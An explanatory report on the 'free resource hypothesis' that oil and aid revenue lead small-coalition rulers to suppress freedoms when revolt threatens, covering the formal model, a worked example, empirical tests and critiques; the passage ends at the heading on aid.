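# The free resource hypothesis: unearned revenue, leader survival and repression

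## How unearned revenue changes a ruler's answer to revolt

The free resource hypothesis is a claim about how rulers respond when their subjects threaten to revolt. Rulers who depend on taxes need people to work, and people work better when they can travel, exchange news and meet. The same freedoms help people organise a revolt. Taking them away weakens the revolt but also reduces tax revenue, which gives the ruler a reason to make concessions instead. Oil revenue and foreign aid do not depend on these freedoms. So, according to the hypothesis, a ruler who has plenty of such income and only a few supporters to keep happy will tend to respond to unrest by suppressing these freedoms.

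The argument comes from Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith, political scientists at New York University. They write of "free resources"; "free resource hypothesis" is only a convenient label. Smith's *The Perils of Unearned Income* (2008) contains the formal proof, and in it he also explains why people work more or less as public goods change. The two set out the model and a numerical example in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (2008; journal issue dated 2009). In *Leader Survival, Revolutions and the Nature of Government Finance* (2010), they restate the theory in words and test it on how long individual leaders last. They report statistical support for it in both joint papers.

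Bueno de Mesquita and Smith wanted partly to explain the "resource curse", the observation that undemocratic countries rich in natural resources do worse than those with fewer. They were also unhappy with Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's well-known account of democratisation, in which a threat of revolution forces the rich to share power. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith read it, the threat comes from outside and the regime has no way to buy off some of the poor. They wanted a model in which the ruler's own policies make a revolution more or less likely.

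### Selectorates, coalitions and loyalty

The model extends selectorate theory, which the two men had developed with Randolph Siverson and James Morrow in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The theory describes a country by the sizes of nested groups. N is the whole population. The selectorate, S, is made up of the people who have a real say in choosing the leader and a chance of joining the leader's supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in office.

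Where voters elect a president directly, S is roughly all adults and W is half of S. In a Westminster parliament a leader needs half the voters in half the districts, so W is about a quarter of S. Military juntas and monarchies usually have far smaller coalitions, made up of officers or aristocrats. Regimes therefore lie along a scale, with no sharp line between democracies and dictatorships.

Leaders reward their supporters with private goods, such as a padded procurement contract, which go only to members of the winning coalition, and with public goods, such as national defence, which benefit everyone in the country. Private goods have to be given to each member separately, so their total cost grows with the size of the coalition (W), while a public good costs the same however many supporters enjoy it. Small coalitions therefore get mostly private goods. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith give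 the example of military spending: where the coalition is small, contracts for cronies and luxuries for officers matter more than an army that can fight.

Private rewards also make supporters afraid to leave. A rival may offer one of the leader's supporters a great deal of money to defect. He needs that person now, but once in office he can reshuffle the coalition to bring in people he likes better (personal preferences known in the theory as "affinities"). The sitting leader has already reshuffled her coalition, so her supporters can expect their rewards to continue. If the rival will eventually pick W people from a selectorate of S, a defector's chance of being among them is only W/S. With a small coalition and a large selectorate, that chance is tiny and the loss from exclusion is large. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call the resulting attachment to the incumbent a loyalty norm. It lets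 the leader pay supporters less than the rival offers and keep the difference.

Some public goods also help people organise. A person who wants to join a demonstration in the next town can't do so if she never hears about it or has no way of getting there. The 2010 paper uses the term "coordination goods" for goods such as a free press, freedom of assembly and transparent government; the earlier joint paper calls them "core public goods". Free resources are government income that depends little on citizens' economic effort, such as oil rents and foreign aid. The authors admit that the word "free" is ironic, for reasons the model shows.

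### The model

In every period the leader announces a level of public goods, g, and a private reward, z, for each coalition member. A challenger from within the system makes a counter-offer, and the leader falls if even one coalition member defects. If the leader survives this challenge, a revolutionary asks ordinary residents to rebel, promising a democratic coalition of half the population. The policies take effect only after these challenges. The leader wants above all to stay in office, and beyond that to have as much money left over as possible.

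The budget sets the limit on all of this:

R + N·r·φ(g) ≥ p·g + W·z

The left side is income, where R is free resources, r is the tax rate, and φ(g) is each resident's output, which rises with public goods but at a diminishing rate. The right side is spending, where p is the price of a unit of public goods. Because the tax rate is fixed, a leader can raise tax revenue only by making people more productive.

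The challenger, who has nothing to lose, offers to spend the entire budget on the mix of goods that a coalition of size W would like best. Call that mix ĝ and ẑ. People value public goods at v(g) and private goods at u(z), and they discount each future period by a factor δ. The challenger can promise ẑ now but cannot promise a place in the later coalition, and so the incumbent keeps her supporters as long as

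v(g) + u(z) + [δ/(1 − δ)]·(1 − W/S)·u(z) ≥ v(ĝ) + u(ẑ)

The term with (1 − W/S) represents the loyalty norm. It measures the future private goods that a defector would probably lose, and it shrinks as W approaches S.

Residents thinking about revolt make a different comparison. A revolt costs each rebel k and succeeds with probability ρ(g), which rises with g because public goods help people organise. Success brings the revolutionary's immediate offer, v(ĝ_D) + u(ẑ_D), and then whatever life under the new institutions is worth, written here as Δ. Otherwise residents go on receiving the incumbent's public goods. They stay at home if

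ρ(g)·[v(ĝ_D) + u(ẑ_D) + Δ − v(g)/(1 − δ)] ≤ k

Public goods appear twice on the left, with opposite effects. More of them makes success likelier, but it also makes success less worth having.

This is why leaders with mid-sized coalitions face the threat of revolt. A leader with a very small coalition provides few public goods, so people are miserable but cannot organise. One with a very large coalition provides so many that people could organise easily but don't want to. Between these extremes, people are free enough to organise and unhappy enough to revolt. The leader must then change the level of public goods, g, from what she would otherwise choose until revolt is no longer worthwhile. She can cut public goods, which Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call contraction, or raise them, which they call expansion.

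Contraction also helps the leader by making supporters more afraid of exclusion, since they come to depend more on private goods to make up for the public goods they have lost. But every one of the W members needs that compensation, so contraction becomes more expensive as the coalition grows, and past some size the leader does better by expanding. There are always some threatened coalitions for which contraction is provably the best answer, provided that the threatened range does not begin at zero.

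Revolutions never happen in the equilibria studied, because the leader anticipates the threat and adjusts. She cannot raise k by jailing or killing rebels, so the equations do not include physical repression. "Suppression" here means only a lower g.

### A worked example

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith illustrate the model with a country of 10,000 people, all of them in the selectorate. Public goods cost 200 a unit, free resources are 1,000, the tax rate and the discount factor are both 0.5, and revolt costs each rebel 7. The functions v, u and φ are all square roots. The chance that a revolt succeeds follows an S-shaped curve that passes one half at g = 270:

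ρ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(−(g − 270)/60))

In the paper's numerical example, a leader whose coalition has between 39 and 662 members faces a credible threat of revolt. The leader can prevent it by cutting public goods to about 233 or raising them to about 465, and prefers to cut them if the coalition has no more than 494 members.

The example can be reworked from the equations if we assume, for Δ, that after a successful revolution the average citizen gets what a leader with a coalition of 5,000 would provide if no further revolt threatened. The results match the printed ones except at the upper end of the threatened range, which comes out at about 642 instead of 662. The printed figure looks like a slip, because the leader who would supply 465 units without a threat of revolt is the one with a coalition of 642.

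The paper does not print the leader's accounts, but they can be calculated from the same equations. The table shows them for two coalition sizes, first with the original free resources and then with R raised to 20,000. All its figures were calculated for this report and, except for g, are rounded to the nearest ten.

| R | W | Response | g | Taxes | Cost of public goods | Cost of private goods | Left for the leader |
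|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | cut | 234 | 76,420 | 46,720 | 14,320 | 16,380 |
| 1,000 | 300 | raise | 465 | 107,850 | 93,060 | 4,150 | 11,650 |
| 1,000 | 600 | cut | 234 | 76,420 | 46,720 | 22,500 | 8,200 |
| 1,000 | 600 | raise | 465 | 107,850 | 93,060 | 4,990 | 10,810 |
| 20,000 | 300 | cut | 202 | 71,140 | 40,490 | 27,720 | 22,930 |
| 20,000 | 300 | raise | 625 | 125,040 | 125,070 | 5,150 | 14,820 |
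| 20,000 | 600 | cut | 202 | 71,140 | 40,490 | 44,760 | 5,900 |
| 20,000 | 600 | raise | 625 | 125,040 | 125,070 | 5,690 | 14,270 |

Without a threat of revolt, the leader with 300 supporters and 1,000 in free resources would supply about 384 units of public goods and keep about 15,500. Under threat, she cuts public goods to 234 units and keeps about 16,400, so the threat makes her slightly richer. Each supporter's private goods rise from 22 units to 48, but supporters are worse off overall because they also lose public goods. They stay loyal because a defector would have only a 3 percent chance of a place in the next leader's lasting coalition.

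A leader with 600 supporters would have to spend 22,500 on the private goods that go with a cut, and does better by giving the public what it wants.

### What more free resources do

Raising R from 1,000 to 20,000 has several effects, some of which support the hypothesis. People have more reason to rebel, because a democratic government would spend the windfall on them and the present one does not. To deter them by suppression, the leader must now cut public goods to 202 instead of 234. The leader with 300 supporters earns about 22,900 by doing so, up from 16,400. The gain is larger with a smaller coalition. A leader who needs only 50 supporters keeps about 13,600 of the additional 19,000.

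The threat also spreads, and now covers coalitions of about 9 to 928 people. Yet the point at which leaders switch from cutting to raising falls from 494 to about 449. Small increases in R lower it too, to about 490 at R = 2,000. In this example, more free resources make suppression deeper and, for leaders with few supporters, more profitable, but they slightly lower the largest coalition size at which a leader will choose it. Most of the newly threatened coalitions are large, and their leaders respond by expanding.

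That is awkward for Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, who use the opposite pattern to argue that a leader with abundant free resources is likely to contract. They derive mathematically only that, as free resources grow, the threatened range starts at a smaller coalition and leaders who contract must cut further. In their simulations, the switching point also "typically" rises and the range extends upwards, but they say the direction of both effects depends on the parameters and functions chosen. In their own published example, the range extends upwards but the switching point falls.

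The switching point falls because R has two opposing effects on it, and the downward one is larger. R raises the prize of revolution, which makes expansion very expensive because the leader would have to supply 625 units to satisfy people who were previously content with 465. If that were the only change, the switching point would rise to about 733. But R also gives the challenger inside the regime more to offer, and the incumbent has to match it, mostly with private goods. The cost of matching it rises fastest if she has cut public goods and already has to compensate her supporters heavily. With only the challenger's offer changed, the switching point would drop to about 316. The two effects together give 449. With a different choice of functions, the switching point could easily rise instead.

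The second effect can be strong. If the leader with 600 supporters insisted on cutting, an additional 19,000 in free resources would leave her about 2,300 poorer.

### The verbal argument and the equations

The hypothesis began with a slightly different argument. In their prose, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say that suppression damages the economy, which makes it unattractive to leaders who depend on taxes, while leaders with free resources can suppress "with little if any damage to their revenue". The 2009 paper concludes similarly. A reader would therefore expect the equations to include a loss of tax revenue that deters poor rulers from suppression but that oil makes bearable.

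Tax revenue falls when the leader cuts public goods. With 300 supporters it drops from about 97,900 to 76,400, but the leader saves about 30,000 on public goods, so the treasury still gains. In general, a leader who faces no revolt keeps adding public goods even when another unit costs more than it raises in taxes, because her supporters like them. A small cut from that level must therefore improve the balance, whatever R is. A deep enough cut could reverse this, but in the example she would have to go below about 156 units, and neither cut in the table goes that far.

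Free resources don't reduce the loss either. R is a fixed sum that enters the budget whether the leader cuts public goods or raises them, so it drops out when she compares the two. It affects her choice only through what the revolutionary and the challenger can offer. In the model, revenue that does not depend on anyone's work is worth seizing, and the least expensive way for a leader with few supporters to protect it is to keep outsiders disorganised.

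The verbal argument may still be right. It would hold for a freedom that costs the treasury almost nothing and that the ruler already grants in full. Censoring a newspaper saves little public money and may well reduce tax revenue. The model can't represent this because it treats press freedom and paved roads as a single public good with one price. So the proof does not establish the mechanism that makes the hypothesis intuitive, which is that tax-dependent rulers refrain from censorship because they fear losing revenue. Evidence for that mechanism would have to come from elsewhere.

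The equations also imply that free resources reduce public goods only when there is a threat of revolt. Without that threat, raising R to 20,000 would increase public goods from about 384 to 459 for the leader with 300 supporters, though Bueno de Mesquita and Smith predict no change in that case.

### After the threat

A leader's answer to revolt can also change the size of the coalition. Leaders nearly always want a smaller one. Their supporters usually resist, even those who would get a bigger share if they stayed, because no one can be sure of staying. A purge therefore has to come as a surprise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein called the leading figures of the government to a meeting six days after taking over the Iraqi presidency in July 1979. He announced a plot that was probably fictional and read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time. Guards led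 them out, and those who remained cheered. The regime later executed 22 of the 68.

Cutting public goods makes such purges easier. Supporters run the same risk of exclusion as before, but those who survive the purge now gain more from it, because private goods make up more of what they receive. Outsiders have no reason to object, because the leader will keep public goods at the same low level whether the coalition is slightly larger or slightly smaller. If the leader has instead expanded public goods, she is giving private goods to a small coalition and public goods to the public. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that enlarging the coalition can then suit everyone, including the leader, because her supporters and the public come to want the same things. However, the larger coalition will later be harder for her to hold together.

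## What Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in their own data

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith tested the theory twice. Their 2009 paper examined how freedoms and institutions changed in each country over the following five years, and their 2010 article examined how long individual leaders stayed in office. Most of the results are in the direction they predicted. But the hypothesis is about what rulers do when revolt threatens, and their evidence for that is weaker than their evidence for a general association between oil and unfree government.

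### Turning coalitions, freedoms and threats into numbers

No one outside a regime can count the supporters its ruler needs, so Bueno de Mesquita and Smith infer the size of the winning coalition (W) from institutions. A country gets one point if the regime is not military, one if the ruler neither inherited power nor won it in a rigged, unopposed election, one if recruitment to the top job is open, and one if it has a competitive party system. The total is divided by four, giving a score of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. They repeat the tests with a democracy score from Polity, a dataset that grades countries' political institutions. This isn't much of an independent check, because three of the four points for W also come from Polity.

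Their index of coordination goods averages four measures: the civil liberties score from the monitoring group Freedom House, the number of radios per thousand people, the number of general strikes, and whether the government's tax revenue appears in a standard economic dataset. The last three stand in for access to news, freedom of assembly and transparency. Some of these are weak proxies. A state that hardly taxes anyone may have little tax revenue to report, so an oil state would look secretive however its ruler treats the press. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith got similar results using the civil liberties score alone, which removes much of this worry.

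Threat is the hardest thing to measure because a competent ruler acts before a revolt happens. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith call their measure "admittedly rudimentary". They count anti-government demonstrations, riots, general strikes, attempted assassinations and revolutions, and compare each count with the one five years earlier. If the average of the standardised changes is above zero, they classify the threat as rising.

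General strikes therefore count in the test both as evidence that people can assemble freely and as evidence that the ruler is in danger. When strikes die down, the index records a loss of freedom, whether the police broke them up or the strikers got what they wanted. The check that uses civil liberties alone helps here too, at least with the outcome.

It is also odd that 1,258 of the 1,767 country-years in the main test count as rising threat. The likely cause is the standardising, which subtracts the average change from every country's change. If unrest fell slightly on average, a country with no unrest would score above zero and be counted as "rising". The replication files would show how often this happened.

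### Freedoms five years later

The main test predicts a country's index of coordination goods five years ahead from W, the index's current level, oil exports and aid as shares of GDP, income, population and the year. It covers about 108 countries between 1972 and 1994. The table shows how much the predicted index changes when oil exports or aid are higher by 10% of GDP. The figures are multiples of the printed coefficients, and a change of 0.10 is about a fifth of a standard deviation.

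| | Threat rising | Threat falling |
|---|---|---|
| Oil, smallest coalitions | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Oil, largest coalitions | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Aid, smallest coalitions | −0.12 | −0.02 |
| Aid, largest coalitions | −0.02 | −0.09 |

The left-hand column is what the theory predicts. When the threat rises, oil and aid are associated with fewer freedoms where the coalition is small, but have no significant association where it is large. This pattern holds when Bueno de Mesquita and Smith control for shocks common to a region in a given year, and when they exclude the most democratic countries.

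The right-hand column is harder to reconcile with the hypothesis, which predicts that free resources should make no difference when the threat is falling. Aid fits this reasonably well, but oil's estimated effect is at least as strong as before and still significant at the 1% level. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe the effects without a threat as "muted", partly because the sum of the oil and aid coefficients is not significant (p = 0.106). The sum is not significant mostly because the aid estimate is so noisy, and it becomes significant when they use the Polity score in place of W (p = 0.016).

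The theory could still hold if oil-rich rulers suppress early, since protests may then fall because of suppression and not because the ruler is safe. But in that case splitting the sample by past unrest doesn't separate threatened rulers from safe ones, and we can't use the test to learn whether the threat matters. The table does show that small-coalition oil exporters ended up less free than otherwise similar countries, whether or not unrest was growing.

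In a footnote, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith report that health measures lack the strong dependence on free resources that they found for coordination goods, but they give no figures. This fits their verbal argument, since clinics do little to help people organise a revolt and rulers have no reason to close them. It fits their equations less well, because the single public good in them covers clinics as well as newspapers. The footnote also makes it harder to argue from these tests that unearned revenue makes rulers neglect their subjects' welfare.

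The 2009 paper also tests whether the coalition itself shrinks. Under rising threat, oil exports worth 10% of GDP are associated with a fall in W of about 0.02 in countries with fairly small coalitions. Since W moves in steps of 0.25, that is equivalent to roughly one country in twelve dropping a step. Under rising threat, aid is associated with democratisation if W is already above about 0.3 and with the reverse below that, although the estimate for the smallest coalitions is significant only with the Polity score. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith mention Chad and Turkmenistan as examples of countries where rulers with free resources strengthened their hold on power. Chad changed its law in 2005 to allow the president a third term, and Turkmenistan's president had himself declared president for life in 1999. Peru and Bulgaria faced similar threats without much oil or aid and became more democratic.

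### How long leaders last

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2010 article uses a dataset of when national leaders entered and left office. The figures below come from the working paper and may differ from the published tables in the *American Journal of Political Science*.

The analysis estimates a hazard rate, the chance that a leader still in office will lose it in the next short period. For leaders with the smallest coalitions, the hazard after five years is less than a sixth of what it was after one month, while for those with the largest coalitions it hardly changes. The loyalty norm implies this pattern because it protects a leader only once she has reshuffled her coalition. In most versions of the model, each standard deviation of growth in protest raises the risk of removal by 20 to 30%, but only for small-coalition leaders.

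The estimated effect of unearned revenue on leader survival depends heavily on the measure used. Non-tax revenue worth 10% of GDP cuts a small-coalition leader's risk of removal by about half. Oil exports of the same size cut it by about 20%, but that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. When the model includes both oil and aid, neither has a significant effect. None of these revenue sources has a detectable benefit for large-coalition leaders.

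So the strong result is for non-tax revenue, and it is not obvious what this variable captures. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith took it from the political scientist Kevin Morrison and describe it as total government spending minus tax revenue. On that description it would include borrowed money, and lenders may prefer governments that they expect to last. It is also surprisingly weakly correlated with oil (0.12) and aid (0.16), the two resources that the theory is mostly about. The survival models also compare different countries, so a lasting difference between countries could produce the same result.

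Bueno de Mesquita and Smith include physical repression only as a control, in one model that adds an index of torture, extrajudicial killing, disappearance and political imprisonment. The index does not predict survival for leaders with either small or large coalitions, but non-tax revenue still predicts survival. They did not test whether violence works better for leaders who have free resources, so their results do not show that oil makes it safe for a ruler to shoot or jail protesters.

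### What protest does in an oil state

The most direct evidence for the hypothesis is in a different part of the 2010 article, where Bueno de Mesquita and Smith examine how coalition size (W) changes over three years. In countries with the smallest coalitions and no oil, growing protest tends to be followed by a larger coalition. This relation weakens as oil exports increase, and then reverses. The coefficients of the model that includes oil but not aid imply that the reversal comes when oil exports reach about 6% of GDP, above which growing protest tends to be followed by a smaller coalition.

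They then add country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself over time. This matters because Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. The direct effects of oil and aid disappear, which suggests that growth in oil exports or aid receipts does not by itself make a country more autocratic. But the interaction between oil and rising protest stays almost the same size and is still significant at the 1% level.

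This is a better result than anything in the 2009 paper, because it concerns the response to unrest and permanent differences between countries can't explain it. The effect is small, though. The coefficients with country fixed effects imply that three years after a sharp rise in protest, of two points on their index, W would be about 0.02 higher in a smallest-coalition state with no oil and about 0.03 lower in one with oil exports worth 10% of GDP. The result is also specific to oil. Neither aid nor non-tax revenue changes the effect of protest on coalition size, even though non-tax revenue was the measure that predicted survival. The outcome is also coalition size, rather than the press freedom or freedom of assembly that rulers suppress according to the hypothesis.

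Bueno de Mesquita and Smith rely more on cases for their evidence about aid. They cite the political scientist Nicolas van de Walle, who suggests that Benin and Zambia democratised after international lenders withdrew support during a crisis, whereas French money helped the governments of Cameroon and Côte d'Ivoire survive without reform.

The last tests examine what causes protest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith include earthquakes because leaders cannot foresee them and so cannot prevent the unrest that follows. In the smallest coalitions, a serious earthquake raises the level of protest by about a fifth of a standard deviation. A one-step improvement in press freedom, from "not free" to "partly free" or from "partly free" to "free", has a slightly larger effect. Neither has a significant effect where the coalition is large. The press result supports an important step in their argument, that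 a freer press makes it easier to organise against a dictator. The press effect falls by about half and loses significance in the model with country fixed effects and non-tax revenue, but it holds up when oil and aid replace non-tax revenue.

Free resources do not predict the level of protest. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith take this to mean that leaders have already dealt with the danger, but the result would look the same if free resources had no effect on protest. Although they call the earthquakes a natural experiment, they use them only to explain protest. They do not compare how oil-rich and oil-poor rulers treated the press after an earthquake, which would have been a much more direct test of the hypothesis.

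### Does W measure anything besides democracy?

All of these tests depend on W, the measure of coalition size. The main criticism of it is in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (Clarke and Stone 2008), which re-ran the tests in the 2003 book that launched selectorate theory. In that book, Bueno de Mesquita, Smith and their coauthors wanted to show that coalition size matters separately from democracy, which is difficult because the two have a correlation of about 0.8. They controlled for democracy using only the part of it that W and S could not predict. Clarke and Stone prove that this method attributes to W everything it shares with democracy, so the estimate for W is the same as if democracy had been left out of the equation.

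When Clarke and Stone restored the actual control variables, 33 of the 70 coefficients they checked either lost significance or became significant in the opposite direction. The book's findings on core public goods, the category closest to the freedoms in the free-resource tests, were among those that failed. Clarke and Stone also object that W takes only five values, though they acknowledge that the theory could be right and the data at fault.

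Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who wrote the book, replied in the same issue of the journal with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008). They accepted the statistical criticism but not the conclusion. They presented new tests that control for the elements of democracy other than coalition size (W), and maintained that coalition size predicts the provision of public and private goods.

The free-resource papers don't use the faulty procedure, but the 2009 tests never include W and the Polity score in the same regression. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith get much the same results with either measure, so one could restate the findings as "oil is bad for freedom in undemocratic countries" and lose very little. That would be enough for many purposes, but not to support the model, in which rulers with small coalitions suppress because they have few people to compensate.

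Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have since built a finer measure of W, described in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats* (2022). It combines expert ratings from V-Dem, a large project that codes political institutions, of how independent the election authority is, how independent opposition parties are, how hard it is to form or join a party, and whether succession runs through a family, the military or a single party. The new W takes thousands of values, which answers the complaint about five values. In *A new indicator of coalition size* (2022), they compared it with eight common measures of regime type on 30 policy outcomes and report that it generally did better, including among non-democracies. It does less to address the overlap with democracy, since independent elections and free opposition parties are a large part of what most people mean by democracy. A V-Dem policy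 brief describes a more direct approach, in which experts estimate the size and social identity of the groups that support a regime.

### Later tests

In *Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use the new W to revisit how rulers respond to threats. They now estimate each leader's risk of revolution and of a coup from the leader's health and time in office, recent protest, the economy and the country's institutions, instead of relying on whether unrest rose or fell. They then test whether these risks predict a change in W. Coalitions tend to grow when the risk of revolution is high, particularly if they were small or medium-sized to begin with, and to shrink when the risk of a coup is high, as leaders purge their supporters.

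Their reported models contain no measure of oil, aid or other free resources. The models show that rulers under threat from the masses tend on average to liberalise, but not whether oil reverses this tendency, as the hypothesis predicts. Algeria, one of their examples, doesn't fit the hypothesis well. It is a major exporter of oil and gas, yet after weeks of mass protest in 2019 the regime's own insiders removed President Abdelaziz Bouteflika.

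*Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) studies how leaders' policies change the longer they stay in power. It covers 165 countries from 1970 to 2019, with country and year fixed effects, and includes resource rents only as a control variable. Higher rents are associated with slightly less equal access to public services and a slightly larger share of private goods. They have no significant link to freedom of assembly, restrictions on the press, torture or political terror.

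That appears to count against the hypothesis, which is about assembly and the press more than public services. However, these are averages over all countries and years, and the prediction applies only to rulers with small coalitions who face a threat of revolt. Melnick and colleagues did not test whether rents matter more in those cases. Such a test would need a continuous W, estimates of the risk of revolution, and data on resource rents, and Bueno de Mesquita and Smith have used each of these in at least one paper.

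## What other studies say about oil, aid, repression and welfare

Other scholars have mostly tested the hypothesis one part at a time. There is fairly good evidence that oil helps undemocratic regimes last, and some evidence that it is associated with harsher repression. Scholars disagree about whether oil makes countries less democratic in general, and aid seems to have different effects from oil. The hypothesis is weakest on welfare, because some oil-rich rulers became generous to their people just when revolt threatened.

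### Survival

In *Oil, Nontax Revenue, and the Redistributional Foundations of Regime Stability* (2009), Morrison had already used his measure of non-tax revenue to study regimes instead of individual leaders, in 104 countries between 1973 and 2001. He counted a regime change mainly when a country's Polity score, which runs from −10 to 10, moved at least three points in either direction. Regimes with more non-tax revenue changed less often. A fall from the 90th to the 10th percentile of non-tax revenue would raise the estimated probability of a regime change by 132% for a dictatorship with a score of −7 and by 1,171% for a democracy with a score of 7.

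Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found no such benefit for leaders with large coalitions, but the two results are compatible, because voters can remove a president without ending democracy. The result for democracies suggests that revenue can stabilise a regime without repression. In Morrison's explanation, governments use the money to satisfy whoever might overthrow them. Democracies tax the rich less, which gives the rich less reason to back a coup, and dictatorships spend more on the poor.

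He found both patterns in the data. His estimates for dictatorships imply that an extra dollar of non-tax revenue per person eventually goes with about 38 cents more spending on health, education, housing and welfare. However, when he separated the sources of revenue, income from state-owned enterprises (which include national oil companies) had no significant link to social spending.

In *The Politics of the Resource Curse*, Ross (2013) reviewed the research and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable. This is probably the best-supported part of the hypothesis. But rulers could last longer because they suppress people, buy them off, or can pay their soldiers, and we can't tell which from survival alone.

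Bermeo's *Aid Is Not Oil* (2016) also points out a problem with how Bueno de Mesquita and Smith measured survival. Their data give every leader in a year the coalition size that the country had at the end of that year. If protesters overthrow a dictator in June and the country is democratic by December, the fallen dictator enters the data with a large coalition. That would make leaders with small coalitions look safer than they were.

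### Violence, parties and the press

*Political repression in autocratic regimes* (Bove, Platteau and Sekeris, 2018) examined physical repression in up to 119 dictatorships between 1981 and 2003, using the Political Terror Scale, which grades imprisonment, torture and killing by the state on five levels. Countries with more oil and gas income, larger reserves or larger new discoveries had more repression, even at the same level of protest. The result for discoveries is the most informative because rulers have little control over when someone finds oil, whereas repression could affect how much a country produces.

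The size of the effect is unclear. Bove and colleagues estimate that a 50% increase in reserves raises repression by about 0.35 points on the scale. Their coefficient for oil and gas income implies that doubling that income raises repression by only about 0.01 points in the short run. Oil exports and the discovery of giant fields had no significant effect. They entered oil and protest into the model separately, so they did not test whether oil changes how a ruler responds to protest.

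In the model of Bove and colleagues, oil makes a revolution more tempting, so the ruler needs more force to prevent one. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model is similar in that free resources make the state more worth seizing. The models differ on how the ruler treats supporters. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, suppression makes purges easier, whereas in Bove and colleagues' model, members of the elite help the ruler control everyone else, so a richer ruler purges fewer of them. Bove and colleagues found fewer purges where oil discoveries were larger. This is only weak evidence against Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, because the data also count purges of the opposition, and neither reserves nor oil and gas income had a significant effect.

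Bove and colleagues cite earlier work that also links resources to repression, including a 2013 study of oil and gas by Jacqueline DeMeritt and Joseph Young. Courtenay Conrad and DeMeritt found in another 2013 study that governments with unearned revenue avoid repression if they have to worry about elections. This fits the claim that free resources are more dangerous where the ruler needs few supporters.

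The hypothesis is mainly about freedoms, though, and the best evidence on freedoms comes from changes in world prices. Caselli and Tesei (2016), in *Resource Windfalls, Political Regimes, and Political Stability*, studied how a country's Polity score changes after the price of its main export rises. Most countries are too small to influence these prices, so domestic politics is unlikely to explain them. They compared each of 131 countries with itself over time, using data from 1962 to 2009. Autocracies became more autocratic after price rises, while democracies showed no significant change. The effect was largest in the milder autocracies and close to zero in the harshest.

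Kazakhstan is one of their examples. Oil prices had been rising by an average of 27% a year when President Nursultan Nazarbayev introduced strict rules for registering political parties in 2002. The number of legal parties fell from 19 to 8 within a year, and Nazarbayev imprisoned two leaders of the main opposition party on corruption charges.

The average effect is much smaller than this. If a mild autocracy (a Polity score of −2) sees its export price rise by 10% a year for three years, the estimates imply that its score falls by about 0.1 points the following year. For a country with a score of −6, the fall is about half that. Caselli and Tesei give long-run effects of 1.65 and 0.8 points, but these seem to hold only if the price keeps rising by 10% every year.

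The near-zero effect in the harshest autocracies could fit the model, in which rulers with very small coalitions face no threat of revolt. It fits less well with Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's own results, in which oil was most strongly associated with lost freedoms where coalitions were smallest.

It is also unclear whether the revenue has to be "free". Oil was the main export of 30 of the countries, but coffee was the main export of 11, and growing coffee takes a lot of labour. In Caselli and Tesei's model, a windfall makes rulers more repressive because it raises the value of staying in office. This can happen with coffee too, if a state marketing board controls the exports. The government has to be able to get hold of the money, but it may matter less whether citizens had to work for it.

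On the press, they cite a 2009 article by Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin, which is closer to the verbal argument behind the hypothesis. Egorov, Guriev and Sonin found that oil-rich countries have less free media, especially if they are not democracies, even after controlling for permanent differences between countries. They argue that a dictator without oil needs competent officials and can use newspapers to find out which ones are failing. So a ruler without oil loses something by censoring the press, as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith say. But Egorov, Guriev and Sonin attribute the loss to worse government, while Bueno de Mesquita and Smith attribute it to citizens working less because they cannot communicate.

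### Does oil cause autocracy?

Countries with oil differ from other countries in many ways, and some of these differences may explain why they are undemocratic. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore collected data going back to 1800 to test whether countries become less democratic as they depend more on oil or minerals. They found no evidence of this. The final version appeared in 2011 and became the best-known challenge to the resource curse.

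Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that such a long period hides an important change. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the income from developing countries' oil. Andersen and Ross argue that oil became an obstacle to democracy only after governments took control of that income. If they are right, this supports the free resource hypothesis, which is about the money a ruler receives rather than the oil in the ground.

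Caselli and Tesei's objection is that Haber and Menaldo's measure of oil revenue depends partly on production, which political change can affect. Their own results also help to explain why Haber and Menaldo found no effect. When Caselli and Tesei averaged over all countries, price rises had no significant effect either. The effect appeared only when they separated autocracies from democracies. With country fixed effects, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith similarly found that oil had no direct effect but did affect the response to protest. Haber and Menaldo's finding is therefore strong evidence against the idea that oil generally makes countries autocratic, but much weaker evidence against a hypothesis about threatened rulers with few supporters.

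The geographical pattern may be a bigger problem. Smith and Waldner argue in their book-length review, *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, that oil's harm to democracy is almost entirely limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Elsewhere, since the early 1980s, Latin American oil producers, including Mexico, became democratic, as did Indonesia, while African producers mostly made some progress and then stalled. Smith and Waldner also think few studies deal convincingly with the possibility that politics affects oil wealth. They find signs that oil helps new democracies survive in some places, which would agree with Morrison.

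The Gulf monarchies had no class of large landlords and hardly any state institutions before the mid-twentieth century. If they produce most of the association between oil and autocracy, either of these could be responsible. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's result on oil and protest is less vulnerable to this problem, but it could still arise because the Gulf states respond to protest differently. Repeating the analysis without them would test this.

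### Why aid is different

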